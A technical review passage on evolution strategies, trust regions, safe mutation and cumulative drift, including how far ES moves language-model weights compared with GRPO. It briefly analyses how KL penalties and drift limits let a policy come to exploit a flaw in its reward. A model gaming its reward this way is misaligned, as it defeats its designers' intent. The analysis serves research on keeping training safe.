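The square root shortens the steps of connections that are almost certainly present or absent. The total KL divergence is about η²|g|²/2, where |g|² is the sum of all the gᵢ². Unlike TRPO, this method sets no fixed limit on the divergence in advance, so doubling the signal quadruples it.

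Li and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with three seeds per setting and networks of about 193,000 parameters. The table gives mean returns for the hardest robot, a humanoid with 17 joints. For EC with a fixed KL limit, it shows results with the best limit tried for each population size.

| Population | ES | EC | EC with best fixed limit | SATR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 6,031 | 7,729 | 8,163 | 10,520 |
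| 512 | 922 | 5,462 | 6,592 | 8,928 |
| 256 | 823 | 3,155 | 4,682 | 6,656 |

With 8,192 networks per generation, SATR did slightly better than EC, reaching 13,860 against 12,242. With 128, EC fell to 765 and SATR to 4,908. The researchers conclude that no single fixed limit works well at every population size. In their table, however, one fixed limit beat plain EC at all three sizes, and each time it was either the best fixed limit or within 1% of the best.

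The advantage in small populations looks real, but Li and colleagues' explanation for it is doubtful. They argue that noisy estimates cancel out, which shrinks g and automatically tightens the limit, but less noise cancels out in a smaller population. If rewards were unrelated to the connections and every ρ were 0.5, chance alone would make |g|² about 0.5 with 8,192 networks and about 31 with 128. The limit would be 64 times looser with 128 networks, when the estimate is least reliable.

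A simpler explanation is that SATR takes shorter steps. It multiplies each step by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is never more than one half. Smaller steps accumulate less noise, so EC might have done better with a lower learning rate. The comparison doesn't rule this out, because both methods used the same rate.

The comparison with fixed limits is also in doubt, because the formula printed for that version doesn't match the derivation in the appendix. If the code follows the printed formula, each step's divergence is at least 16 times the stated limit, and the excess grows as connections approach certainty, so the supposedly fixed limit would loosen during training.

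### A limit on the perturbations

Hirschowitz and Ramos (2025), in *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement*, limit the offspring's mutations instead. They train a robot controller with PPO until it is reasonably competent, then refine it with an ES. Gaussian noise occasionally changes a weight by several times σ, so they draw the noise from a triangular distribution centred on zero, which keeps every change within a fixed bound. In the version they describe in most detail, the bound is σ.

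Their program, TD-ES, tries each perturbation in both directions. It ranks all the offspring, standardises the ranks into scores, and moves the parent towards the better member of each pair:

θ_new = θ + (α / (mσ)) · Σᵢ (score of θ + δᵢ − score of θ − δᵢ) · εᵢ

where m is the number of pairs, εᵢ is the triangular noise and δᵢ is the resulting perturbation. The bound applies to the offspring, while the parent's movement also depends on α and on how well the pairs agree. After each update, σ shrinks by 1% until it reaches a minimum.

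They tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm, with nine seeds per task. All three methods had the same total number of simulation steps, and PPO used between two thirds and five sixths of them before ES took over.

| Task | PPO only | PPO, then Gaussian ES | PPO, then TD-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube to a target | 75.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |
| Open a drawer | 67.0% | 75.8% | 97.8% |
| Insert a peg | 53.8% | 57.8% | 72.3% |

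TD-ES results also varied much less between seeds. In the drawer task, their standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 33.2 for Gaussian ES. The average success rate over the middle half of all runs was 85.0% with TD-ES, 73.7% with Gaussian ES and 67.2% with PPO alone.

However, triangular noise with a bound of σ is also smaller on average than Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Its variance is σ²/6, so a typical perturbation is about 41% as long. Hirschowitz and Ramos report that triangular noise reduced the variance of the estimated update by 83.1%, and a sixfold drop in noise variance would by itself reduce it by 83.3%. This match suggests that their experiments used the smaller noise, although they call it "unit-variance", which doesn't fit a bound of σ.

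A fairer test would give both distributions the same variance. The triangular bound would then be about 2.45 standard deviations, which Gaussian noise exceeds in only 1.4% of weights. Removing those outliers might help if a few weights are very sensitive, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The researchers also acknowledge that they tuned the settings for triangular noise. The experiment therefore supports small perturbations more strongly than bounded ones for refining a trained robot controller.

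### Distance between search distributions and distance in behaviour

None of these ES methods checks how much the network's outputs change. According to the TRES supplement, TRES measures distance in parameter space, whereas TRPO measures it in action space. Hirschowitz and Ramos, however, describe TRES as limiting divergence in action space.

The difference becomes extreme in a language model. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports an ES run on Qwen3-4B, which has d = 4.02 billion weights, with N = 30 offspring and a step size α of half of σ. When most of an update is random movement, its squared length is about α²d/N. The KL divergence between the old and new search distributions is therefore

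KL ≈ (α²d/N) / (2σ²) = d / (8N) ≈ 17 million nats

for a single update. The noise scale cancels out because α is a fixed fraction of it. The estimate of length fits the measurements well: the model's total squared drift came within 3.6% of what such random steps would produce.

The total is large because the KL divergence adds up over billions of weights. Each weight's centre moves by about 0.09σ, which contributes 0.004 nats. A TRES-style cap of 0.01 nats per weight would allow a typical movement, but the same cap on the whole search distribution would make the update about 41,000 times shorter and practically halt training.

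Behaviour changes on a much smaller scale. In one reported case of ES fine-tuning, a language model's outputs on the trained task changed by only about 0.2 nats over 100 updates. The same random-walk estimate puts the search distribution's movement over 100 updates at about 1.7 billion nats. The two figures measure different things and need not come from identical runs, but the gap would still be large if either were well off. Most movement in weight space hardly affects the trained task, yet it counts in full towards the divergence between search distributions.

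A small divergence between search distributions doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, because moving a sensitive weight adds no more to the divergence than moving an insensitive one by the same distance.

KL divergence is not a useful measure for TD-ES, which samples from a triangular distribution. If that distribution moves even slightly, the old one can produce some values that the new one cannot, which makes the KL divergence infinite. TD-ES would therefore violate any KL limit on its search distribution, even though it keeps all its offspring close to the parent.

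An evolution strategy could limit behavioural change directly by comparing the old and new parents' outputs on recorded states and shortening the update if they differ too much, much as TRPO's line search does. This check needs no gradients, so it would work even for spiking networks.

### Steps chosen for reward and steps chosen blindly

TRPO and SM-G scale weight changes in a similar way, but only TRPO uses reward to choose their direction. As an example, suppose the earlier model, with outputs 100w₀x₀ and 0.1w₁x₁, has both inputs equal to 1, and reward rises equally with either output. Each output is the mean of a Gaussian distribution over actions with a standard deviation of 1.

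With a limit of 0.01 nats, TRPO raises w₀ by 0.001 and w₁ by 1, which raises both outputs by 0.1. SM-G-ABS with σ = 0.1 typically makes changes of the same sizes, but with random signs. For example, a raw perturbation of (0.1, −0.1) becomes (0.001, −1), which raises one output by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, so the reward doesn't change.

Limiting the distance in weight space gives a different result, even when the step follows the reward gradient. The reward's slope is 100 for w₀ and 0.1 for w₁, so the best step of a given length moves w₀ a thousand times as far as w₁. Almost all the change in behaviour is then in the first output. At fixed σ, limiting the total KL divergence between Gaussian search distributions has the same effect.

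If behaviour the designers didn't want also increases the reward, TRPO's limit shortens each step towards that behaviour without changing the step's direction. With safe mutation, only selection moves the networks towards that behaviour.

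## Whether limits on each generation limit the total change

Safe mutation operators and trust regions compare each new network with the one it came from. But a run can last hundreds of generations, and a network that closely resembles its parent may be very different from the network that started the run. Cumulative drift is the difference between the current network and a fixed earlier one, called the reference network. How large this drift can get depends on how the small changes combine.

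### Adding up small steps

A true distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. So if every offspring lies within a distance e of its parent, a lineage can end up at most ne from where it began after n generations. This bound grows with n, so the limit on each generation does not by itself limit the total change over an unlimited number of generations.

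The square root of the divergence on recorded states behaves like this, as long as the states stay the same. A divergence of 0.005, the target that worked best for SM-R in the small networks, corresponds to a distance of about 0.071. If a network has two outputs between 0 and 1, the largest possible distance is √2, or about 1.41. In the worst case, twenty mutations with a divergence of 0.005 could reverse both outputs in every recorded state.

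People who design trust regions often want to limit each update without limiting the total change. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) limits each update so that the policy stays where its reward estimates are reliable, and notes as an advantage that the limit does not bias the final solution of the improvement step.

Schulman and colleagues proved that no update in the theoretical version of TRPO lowers the reward, so a hundred updates don't lower it either. But the last network can still be far from the first, even if each one is close to the one before it.

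### KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality

Trust regions usually limit KL divergence, which doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For Gaussians of fixed width, it grows with the square of the distance between their centres. Two steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction therefore end 0.04 nats from the start, rather than 0.02, and a hundred end 100 nats away. If the steps go in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up on average, so a hundred steps end only about 1 nat away.

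Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, worked out the exact worst case for two steps between Gaussians whose widths can also change. Two steps of 0.01 nats can end 0.0428 nats away, and two steps of 1 nat can end 8.14 nats away. The worst case occurs when the centre stays still and the distribution narrows twice along the same direction. For small steps of ε₁ and ε₂, the limit is approximately

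ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂) = (√ε₁ + √ε₂)²

so the square root of the KL divergence adds up much as a distance does.

The result can be worse for other distributions. Suppose a robot makes an emergency stop in 0.2% of its decisions. One generation reduces this to 0.01%, and the next reduces it to a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The KL divergences of the two steps are 0.0041 and 0.0036 nats, but the divergence from the first policy to the last is 0.078 nats, about ten times their sum. The second step's divergence is small because KL divergence weights each outcome by how often the old policy produced it, and by then the robot hardly ever made an emergency stop.

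Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in probability between any two distributions, called total variation, to at most √(KL/2). Total variation is a true distance, so the limits for successive generations can be added to limit the total change. TRPO's limit of 0.01 nats allows total variation of at most about 0.071 per generation. The sum is 0.99 after 14 generations and 1.06 after 15, when it no longer restricts the total change because total variation never exceeds 1. Schulman and colleagues use a looser form of the inequality, without the division by 2, and its sum reaches 1 after only ten generations.

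Small changes can add up to a large one, so this isn't just a weakness of the proof. In the earlier example with two actions, a cap of 0.01 nats let the policy raise the better action's probability from 50% to about 57%. If every later generation also uses its full 0.01 nats, the probability reaches about 99% after ten generations, without any generation exceeding the cap.

The cap on each generation has to shrink with the square of the number of generations the guarantee covers. Dailey and colleagues ran their language models for 500 updates. To guarantee that total variation stays below 0.5 over that many updates, the cap would have to be 0.000002 nats per update, which is 1/5,000 of TRPO's limit.

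These figures are also for a single decision. When a policy makes several decisions in a row, their KL divergences add up. If a language model writes 200 tokens with an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the divergence for the whole answer is 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives no useful limit, even after one generation. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists alongside Pinsker's, gives a limit of 0.93 at 2 nats, which allows almost any change.

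### Guarantees over several updates

Some safety methods need a guarantee that lasts more than one update. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains simulated robots under a limit on the penalty for unsafe events, such as collisions. In each round, the program finds the most rewarding behaviour that meets the penalty limit and lies within a KL divergence of ε₂ from the current policy. It then trains the network towards that behaviour, but only lets it move by a smaller amount, ε. If a bad update breaks the penalty limit, the previous policy is still close enough for the next round to find acceptable behaviour again.

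The method extends this to several bad updates in a row for Gaussian policies. According to Xiao and colleagues, it uses a relaxed triangle inequality that *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) proved. If two small steps each have a KL divergence of ε, that inequality limits the total divergence to 8ε, while a newer result lowers the limit to 4ε.

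The difference between the two rules grows quickly when they are applied repeatedly. Over ten steps, the earlier rule would allow roughly 95,000ε, while the new one allows about 100ε. Under the new rule with ε₂ = 0.1, a program could let the network move by about 0.001 nats per update and still recover after ten bad updates.

The per-update limit also helped in practice, since without it the robot failed to meet the cost limit on one task and earned less reward on two others. But the method also recalculates the cost in every round, so it doesn't rely on the new policy being similar to the previous one to keep the robot safe.

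### Random drift and selection

The worst case assumes that every generation moves the behaviour in the same direction. Whether that is realistic depends on selection, as a simple model shows. Suppose a network's behaviour has one measurable trait, such as how close a robot drives to walls. Each offspring's trait equals its parent's plus a random Gaussian change with standard deviation s.

The changes along a randomly chosen line of descent partly cancel. If each change has size s, the typical (root mean square) distance from the start after n generations is s√n, or 10s after 100 generations.

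If a higher value always earns more reward, and the program keeps the best of ten offspring in each generation, the trait rises by about 1.54s per generation. This is because the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. Over 100 generations the trait rises by about 154s, and repeated runs would mostly end within about 12s of that. The mutations are the same size with or without selection, but selection makes the total change 15 times larger by favouring steps in the same direction.

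Animal and plant breeders use the same calculation, known as the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is how far the selected parents exceed the average, h² (the heritability) is the share of that advantage their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. In the example, S is 1.54s. A copied network inherits all its parent's weights, so h² is 1 and R is also 1.54s.

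Noisy rewards reduce the response. If the measurement error is as large as the real variation among the offspring, h² falls to one half. The best-scoring offspring then appears to be 2.18s above the mean, but on average only 1.09s of that is real. The lineage still moves 109s in 100 generations.

A trait that the reward doesn't measure can also move steadily. If mutations' effects on the rewarded trait and on another trait have a correlation of 0.3 and the same standard deviation, the second trait moves about 46s in 100 generations. Even a correlation of 0.065 would move it 10s, as far as chance alone typically moves it.

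The exact numbers differ for an evolution strategy (ES), but the same two kinds of movement occur. Movement along a steady slope in reward grows in proportion to the number of updates, while random movement in directions that don't affect the reward grows with the square root of that number. In the ES runs from *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, nearly all the movement in weight space was random.

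### When selection holds a trait in place

Selection can also prevent drift, an effect biologists call stabilising selection. Suppose the robot earns the most reward at one particular distance from the wall. Once the lineage is near that distance, the best of ten offspring is usually the one nearest to it, and typically misses it by only about a tenth of s. A random line of descent would wander 10s in 100 generations, but this one hardly moves, however long the run lasts.

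*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* gives the equivalent theory for evolution strategies, assuming that reward falls off quadratically around its best point. Along a direction in which the reward curves, each update removes a fixed fraction of the distance to that point and adds random movement. If the fraction is 10%, the typical random displacement levels off at about 2.3 times the random movement of one update. Along a direction in which the reward is flat, nothing removes the displacement, so it keeps growing.

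Selection is a good safeguard for abilities that the network already has and the reward measures, but it doesn't protect behaviour that has no effect on the reward. If the reward keeps rising as behaviour becomes more extreme, or peaks far from the network's current behaviour, selection moves the network steadily in that direction until something stops it.

### A pull towards a reference network

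To limit cumulative drift directly, a program can compare each network with the original. One option is a soft limit, which makes movement away from the reference more costly or partly reverses it. In the model with one trait, suppose the parent moves back by 10% of its distance from the reference in each generation, while selection still adds 1.54s. The two effects balance when

0.1x = 1.54s

so the trait settles at x = 15.4s instead of continuing to 154s and beyond. This resting point isn't fixed. If the program keeps the best of 100 offspring instead of the best of ten, selection adds about 2.51s per generation, and the trait settles at 25s. Halving the pull would double the distance.

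Language-model training more often subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's probability in the reference model by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model exploits a flaw in the reward once in 1,000 attempts, β is 0.2, and every other response gets a reward of 0. If the exploit gets a reward of 1, the best policy uses it about 13% of the time. Doubling the exploit's reward to 2 raises this to about 96%, even though the penalty is unchanged.

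*OmniOPD* (2026) trains a student language model on a stronger teacher's judgements of selected chunks of the student's text. The teacher doesn't judge the text between those chunks, where the student could take shortcuts or write nonsense, so the method applies a soft limit there by penalising KL divergence from a frozen copy of the initial student. The paper cites Pinsker's inequality to argue that this bounds the student's drift. The inequality does bound drift in terms of the final divergence, but the penalty alone doesn't determine how large that divergence will be.

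The original version of GRPO included the penalty, but developers now often leave it out. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* sets it to zero, partly for a cleaner comparison with ES. The paper describes this as common practice and notes that TRL, a widely used training library, also sets the penalty to zero by default.

### A hard limit

A hard limit excludes any network beyond a set distance from the reference. The program could discard offspring outside the limit, or shorten an evolution strategy's update until the new parent is inside it. If the trait may move at most 10s, selection on ten offspring takes it to the boundary in about seven generations. Stronger selection gets it there sooner but can't move it past the boundary.

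If the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds 0.01 nats in a given state, then by Pinsker's inequality every action's probability in that state stays within about 7 percentage points of its original value. This holds for any number of generations, so the steps don't need to be added up.

The cost is that improvements beyond the limit become unreachable. In the model, if reward peaks at 12s, the lineage stops 2s short of it. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) estimates how much room a language model needs in order to learn a solution that it rarely finds. If the reference model succeeds in one of N attempts, raising its success rate to η requires a KL divergence from the reference of at least about

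η ln N − H(η)

H(η) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability η, and is at most about 0.69 nats. Raising a success rate from one in 1,000 to 90% therefore takes about 5.9 nats. With a hard limit of 1 nat, the success rate could reach only about 22%.

The formula applies equally to unwanted rare behaviour. A limit of 1 nat would stop an exploit from rising from 0.1% to 90%, but not from 0.1% to 22%. A limit tight enough to keep rare misbehaviour rare also prevents the model from learning rare skills, because KL divergence depends only on the probabilities.

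### Moving the reference during training

Some methods compromise between comparing the model with its parent and comparing it with the original. Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, argue that a penalty on each step limits how fast the model changes but not how far it moves in total, so many small steps can still add up to poor videos or exploitation of the reward. But they think a fixed reference holds the model back, because the best policy may be far from the original. Their method therefore penalises distance from both the previous policy and a second reference, which it replaces with the current model at regular intervals.

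The table shows the effect of moving the reference in the one-trait model. In the last three columns, the program keeps the best of ten offspring, and in the last two it also applies a 10% pull.

| Generations | Random line of descent | Selection, no pull | Pull to the original | Pull to a reference that moves every 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1s | 1.5s | 1.5s | 1.5s |
| 10 | 3.2s | 15s | 10s | 10s |
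| 100 | 10s | 154s | 15s | 100s |
| 1,000 | 32s | 1,539s | 15s | 1,002s |

Moving the reference slows the drift by about a third but doesn't stop it. Each time the program replaces the reference, it measures from a new starting point that includes all the drift so far. Drift can also build up this way under a hard limit. If a lineage may move at most 10s from its reference, and the reference moves ten times, the total can reach about 100s.

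Zheng and colleagues got mixed results when they trained HunyuanVideo 1.5, a video generator, with two weightings of visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. With equal weights, all four training methods earned more reward without any KL penalty than with a fixed reference, and their own method earned slightly less with the moving reference (0.217) than with the fixed one (0.224). When agreement with the prompt counted twice as much as the other two, the moving reference earned the most reward, 0.807, compared with 0.286 for the fixed reference and −0.122 for no penalty. These comparisons measure reward and video quality, not how far the model ended up from the original.

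Another approach is to tighten the per-generation limit as the drift grows. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) does this because its training data come partly from an earlier policy. The method combines Pinsker's inequality with the triangle inequality for total variation, and derives a limit for the next update:

KL ≤ δ + K/2 − √(K(δ + K/4))

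K is the KL divergence from the earlier policy to the current one. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 nats when K is zero, 0.0038 when K is 0.01, and 0.0008 when K is 0.1.

The limit never reaches zero, so it still sets no maximum on the total change. But if the earlier policy stayed fixed and the steps added up as they do for Gaussians of fixed width, 100 steps in the same direction would end about 2 nats away instead of 100. In practice, the earlier policy changes as new data replace old, which loosens the limit again.

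### Behaviour in states the network no longer visits

Limits on behaviour also depend on the states in which the program compares the networks. Safe mutation and TRPO both use states that the previous network visited. Those states change as the lineage changes, so the measure of change also varies between generations.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a left or a right route, and the left one has a hole that the robot has learned to avoid. At first, the left route makes up 10% of the recorded states. A change of 1 nat in the robot's behaviour there adds 0.1 nats to the average, ten times TRPO's limit, so the program would shorten the step. Selection then favours the right route until the left makes up only 0.1% of the states. The same change now adds 0.001 nats, a tenth of the limit, so the program allows it. Once the robot stops going left, the program no longer checks its behaviour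 there.

The ability to avoid the hole can then disappear without any generation exceeding its limit. Selection no longer preserves it, because no robot goes left and loses reward by falling in. If something later blocks the right route, the robot will go left again using behaviour that nobody has checked for perhaps hundreds of generations.

SM-G could speed up the loss, because as the robot takes the left route less often, weights that matter mainly on that route get larger changes. PDERL's inherited memory would only delay the loss.

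Even with a fixed reference network, the program misses the left route if it compares the original and current networks only on states that the current one visits. It also needs a fixed set of states, with the original network's outputs for each. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* measured drift in roughly this way, using test questions from four tasks, and found that training on one task also changed the models' answers on the others.

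However, a fixed set of states leaves out those that only later networks reach. A program can add these states and run the original network on them too. But if the original never reached them during testing, nobody knows whether its behaviour there is safe, so resembling it is little evidence that a later network is safe.

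## How far language models move under evolution strategies

An evolution strategy (ES) moves a language model's weights much further from their starting point than gradient-based training does, even when both reach similar accuracy. Nearly all of the extra distance is random movement, and a simple law predicts it from the run's settings.

### Fitting ES to billions of weights

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* describes how to run an ES on a large model without running out of memory. Storing 30 altered copies of a model with billions of weights would take a great deal of memory, so the program stores only the random seed behind each perturbation. It regenerates the noise from the seed, adds it to the model layer by layer, tests the result, and then subtracts the noise. It also saves memory because it doesn't need a backward pass.

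Each update used 30 offspring, far fewer than the 10,000 or more that earlier studies used on networks with at most a few million weights. On the Countdown puzzle, ES beat both PPO and GRPO with all seven models tested, by 2 to 28 percentage points.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code on two small models and four mathematical tasks. GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were under five points. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, their GRPO runs reached 56.4% on Countdown, compared with at most 14.8% in the earlier study, so the earlier runs were probably far below GRPO's best performance.

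### A square-root law

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* gives the most detailed measurements of distance. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in sequence: Countdown, mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ). ES ran for 100 updates per task, with 30 offspring per update, σ = 0.0015 and α = 0.00075. GRPO ran for about 80 steps per task, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and no KL penalty. Both methods trained on 200 problems per task, but ES used about 3.7 times as much computation.

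To see how far ES should move the model, consider a single weight that has no effect on the reward. The update changes it by

(α/N) · Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is this weight's part of the i-th perturbation. The perturbations are unrelated to the z-scores and have a variance of 1, so the sum has a variance of ΣZᵢ². That equals N, because z-scores have an average square of 1. The weight's change therefore has a variance of α²/N, and adding this up over d weights gives the update an expected squared length of α²d/N.

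Each update uses fresh noise, so its direction is unrelated to the earlier ones and the squared lengths add up. After T updates,

expected squared distance = α²Td/N

In a model with 4.02 billion weights, each update has a length of about 8.68. The updates point in unrelated directions, so 400 of them move the model only 8.68 × √400, or about 174. If they all pointed the same way, they would move it about 3,470.

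| Total ES updates | Task just learned | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | Measured GRPO distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Countdown | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | Chemistry | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | BoolQ | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The prediction uses only the settings and the number of weights, and it is never off by more than about half a percent, so the distance is not evidence of learning.

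Individual weights change little. After 400 updates, a typical weight had moved by about 0.0027, less than twice the noise that ES adds to it in a single offspring. After the first 100 updates, the parent was a little closer to the original model than each offspring was to its parent.

In a longer test on a single task, the researchers ran ES for 500 updates on the same Qwen model and on Llama-3.2-3B. The squared distance from the start grew in an almost perfectly straight line, at a rate 3.6% below the prediction for Qwen and 2.4% above it for Llama. GRPO's distance levelled off within about 50 steps. At step 79, ES had moved about 72 times as far as GRPO in Qwen and 54 times as far in Llama. The paper gives ratios in the thousands because it compares squared distances.

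The law holds for the large weight matrices, which contain almost all the weights, but it fails for the normalisation weights, which rescale the signals passing between layers. In Llama, most of these reached 90% of their final displacement in the first 130 updates and then barely moved. The researchers think the reward curves more sharply in these directions, so selection holds the weights in place.

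Rounding may also play a part. One set of normalisation weights in Qwen did not move at all in 500 updates. Curvature alone can't explain this, because random noise would still move the weights slightly. But computers often store weights at low precision, so rounding can erase a small change to a large number.

### Useful movement and random movement

The theory in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* divides the movement into signal and diffusion. Signal is the average movement towards higher reward, which resembles the movement in ordinary gradient training. Diffusion is the remaining, random movement, which spreads over all the weights.

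Z-scoring limits the signal, which is the average movement towards higher reward. On a steady slope it is at most α, or 0.00075, per update, even if the slope explains every difference between the offspring's rewards. The update's total length is 8.68. Over 100 updates, however, the signal can reach 0.075, a hundredfold increase, while the diffusion grows only tenfold. The model can therefore learn the task even though diffusion accounts for nearly all of the distance it moves.

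Diffusion also explains why ES changes so many weights. The researchers found that after the first task, 88% of the weights had moved by no more than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with 3.8% under ES. Abdi and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.000001 and found a similar contrast in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 95% of the weights unchanged under GRPO.

Part of this difference arises because GRPO moves the model so little. If a total movement of 1.00 were spread over all 4 billion weights as Gaussian noise, about 47% of them would still count as unchanged at the 0.00001 threshold. The rest of the difference suggests that GRPO concentrates its changes. Stable rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in the change to a weight matrix, also suggests this. After the first task, it averaged about 1,100 for ES and 60 for GRPO.

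### Different directions with no barrier between them

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and only a affects the reward, which is highest at a = 1. Starting from (0, 0), GRPO moves to (1, 0). ES also reaches a = 1, but b drifts to 87. The two movements are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.011, yet every point on the straight line between the two solutions has a = 1 and earns the same reward.

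The researchers use this explanation to account for two of their findings. First, the ES and GRPO movements in Qwen were almost at right angles, with a cosine between 0.0001 and 0.0003. Second, when they mixed the weights of the two trained models in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%, each mixture's accuracy was close to, or above, what a straight line between the two models' accuracies would give. A barrier of poor performance between the solutions should have made the mixtures much worse than either model. However, with only three mixtures on a line about 173 long, the test could have missed a narrow dip in accuracy.

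The measurements don't fit all of this explanation. The theory assumes that both methods reach the same optimum in the directions that matter, and that ES also diffuses in the other directions. If the ES solution contained all of GRPO's movement, the cosine after the first task would be about 0.011, as in the two-weight example. The measured value was about a hundred times smaller, so ES moved only about 0.009 in the direction that GRPO moved 1.00.

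Either much of GRPO's movement was unnecessary, or ES raised accuracy in a different way. The limit on the signal supports this, since ES could not have moved consistently by 1.00 in 100 updates with this step size. The two methods still overlapped somewhat, because the cosine between their movements was higher than the roughly 0.000016 typical of two unrelated directions in 4 billion dimensions.

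### Why the ratio to GRPO varies

Studies differ widely on how much further ES moves a model than GRPO does. In the four-task experiment, the ratio of the two distances was between 87 and 107. Abdi and colleagues report a ratio of about 1,000 after 500 updates on Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ba and colleagues found ratios between 41 and 44 in four models. ES moved these models by 1.9% to 4.2% of the length of the original weight vector, and GRPO moved them by 0.05% to 0.10%.

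The square-root law accounts for some of this variation. Ba and colleagues used a step size of 0.00025, a third of the value in the four-task experiment, which alone makes the ES distance a third as long. Longer training raises the ratio, because the ES distance keeps growing after GRPO's has levelled off. Going from 100 to 500 updates multiplies the ES distance by about 2.2.

The ratio of 1,000 needs another explanation. With 30 offspring and a step size between 0.0005 and 0.00075, typical values in other studies, 500 updates should move a model with 1.5 billion weights by about 80 to 120. At that ratio, GRPO would have moved it by only about 0.1, a tenth as far as in the four-task experiment. So most of the difference between these two studies probably comes from GRPO.

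GRPO's settings differ between the other studies too. Ba and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 with a KL penalty, while the four-task experiment used a rate ten times higher and no penalty. Smaller GRPO steps should have made Ba and colleagues' ratio larger, but it was the smallest of the three. They also trained on much larger sets of problems, which may have given GRPO more time to move. The ratio depends so heavily on both methods' settings that one study's figure is of little use in predicting another's.

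### How many of the changes matter

Ba and colleagues tested how much of the weight movement under ES a model needs. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a fourth on harder mathematics, with 32 offspring per update. They then restored the original value of every weight that had moved by less than a threshold and tested the model again. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500 for the fourth model and on GSM8K for the others.

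| Model | Original | After ES | Changes up to 0.001 undone | Changes up to 0.0015 undone | Changes up to 0.002 undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.3 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.7 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.9 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Undoing the changes below the threshold of 0.001 removed between 62% and 79% of all changes, and accuracy hardly fell. Ba and colleagues conclude that a small set of larger changes produces most of the improvement. The result for Qwen2.5-7B isn't evidence for this conclusion, because ES had made that model slightly worse.

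Undoing most of the changes also brings a model only slightly closer to the original. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 79% of the changes were smaller than 0.001, and undoing them left about 84% of the distance between the model and the original.

A result like this could arise even if the useful movement were spread evenly over all the weights. Suppose the signal pushes a weight slightly upwards, and much larger random noise is added. The weight is then a little more likely to rise a lot than to fall a lot, so the large changes contain more than their share of the signal. For Gaussian noise, the largest 21% of changes contain about two thirds of the signal, and the largest 2.4% contain about a sixth.

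In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest 21% of changes preserved 89% of the gain in accuracy, and the largest 2.4% preserved 13%. These figures are weak evidence that the useful changes are concentrated, though the share of the gain is only a rough measure of the share of the signal, because accuracy need not rise in proportion to the signal. The similar test in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* is more convincing, because the top 5% of changes gave most of the improvement, while an even spread would put only about 28% of the signal in them.

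Ba and colleagues also found that, under ES, normalisation weights accounted for 72 of the 100 largest changes in Llama and 80 of the 100 largest in the DeepSeek model. Under GRPO, the largest changes were all in the layers that take in tokens or produce the final predictions. They suggest that ES adapts a model by rescaling and redirecting its internal signals.

Rounding could explain part of this pattern. In the DeepSeek model, 144 weights tied for the largest change, exactly 1/64. Gaussian noise would almost never produce such ties, so the weights had probably been rounded. In a low-precision format, larger numbers can change only in larger steps, and normalisation weights are often larger than the rest.

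### Reducing the drift

The simplest remedy is to stop earlier. In the runs by Abdi and colleagues, accuracy on Countdown was close to its maximum after about 200 updates. By the square-root law, continuing to 500 would take the model 58% further from the original for almost no gain. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* reports that, when training on one task at a time, 300 updates gave 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points more accuracy than 100 but moved the model 73% further. The four-task experiment in that paper used 100 because longer training damaged performance on earlier tasks.

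Larger populations and smaller steps also reduce diffusion, but both require more computation. Using four times as many offspring per update halves the distance the model moves at random. Cutting the step size to a quarter and making four times as many updates has the same effect. Either change requires testing four times as many offspring in total, while useful progress on a steady slope stays the same.

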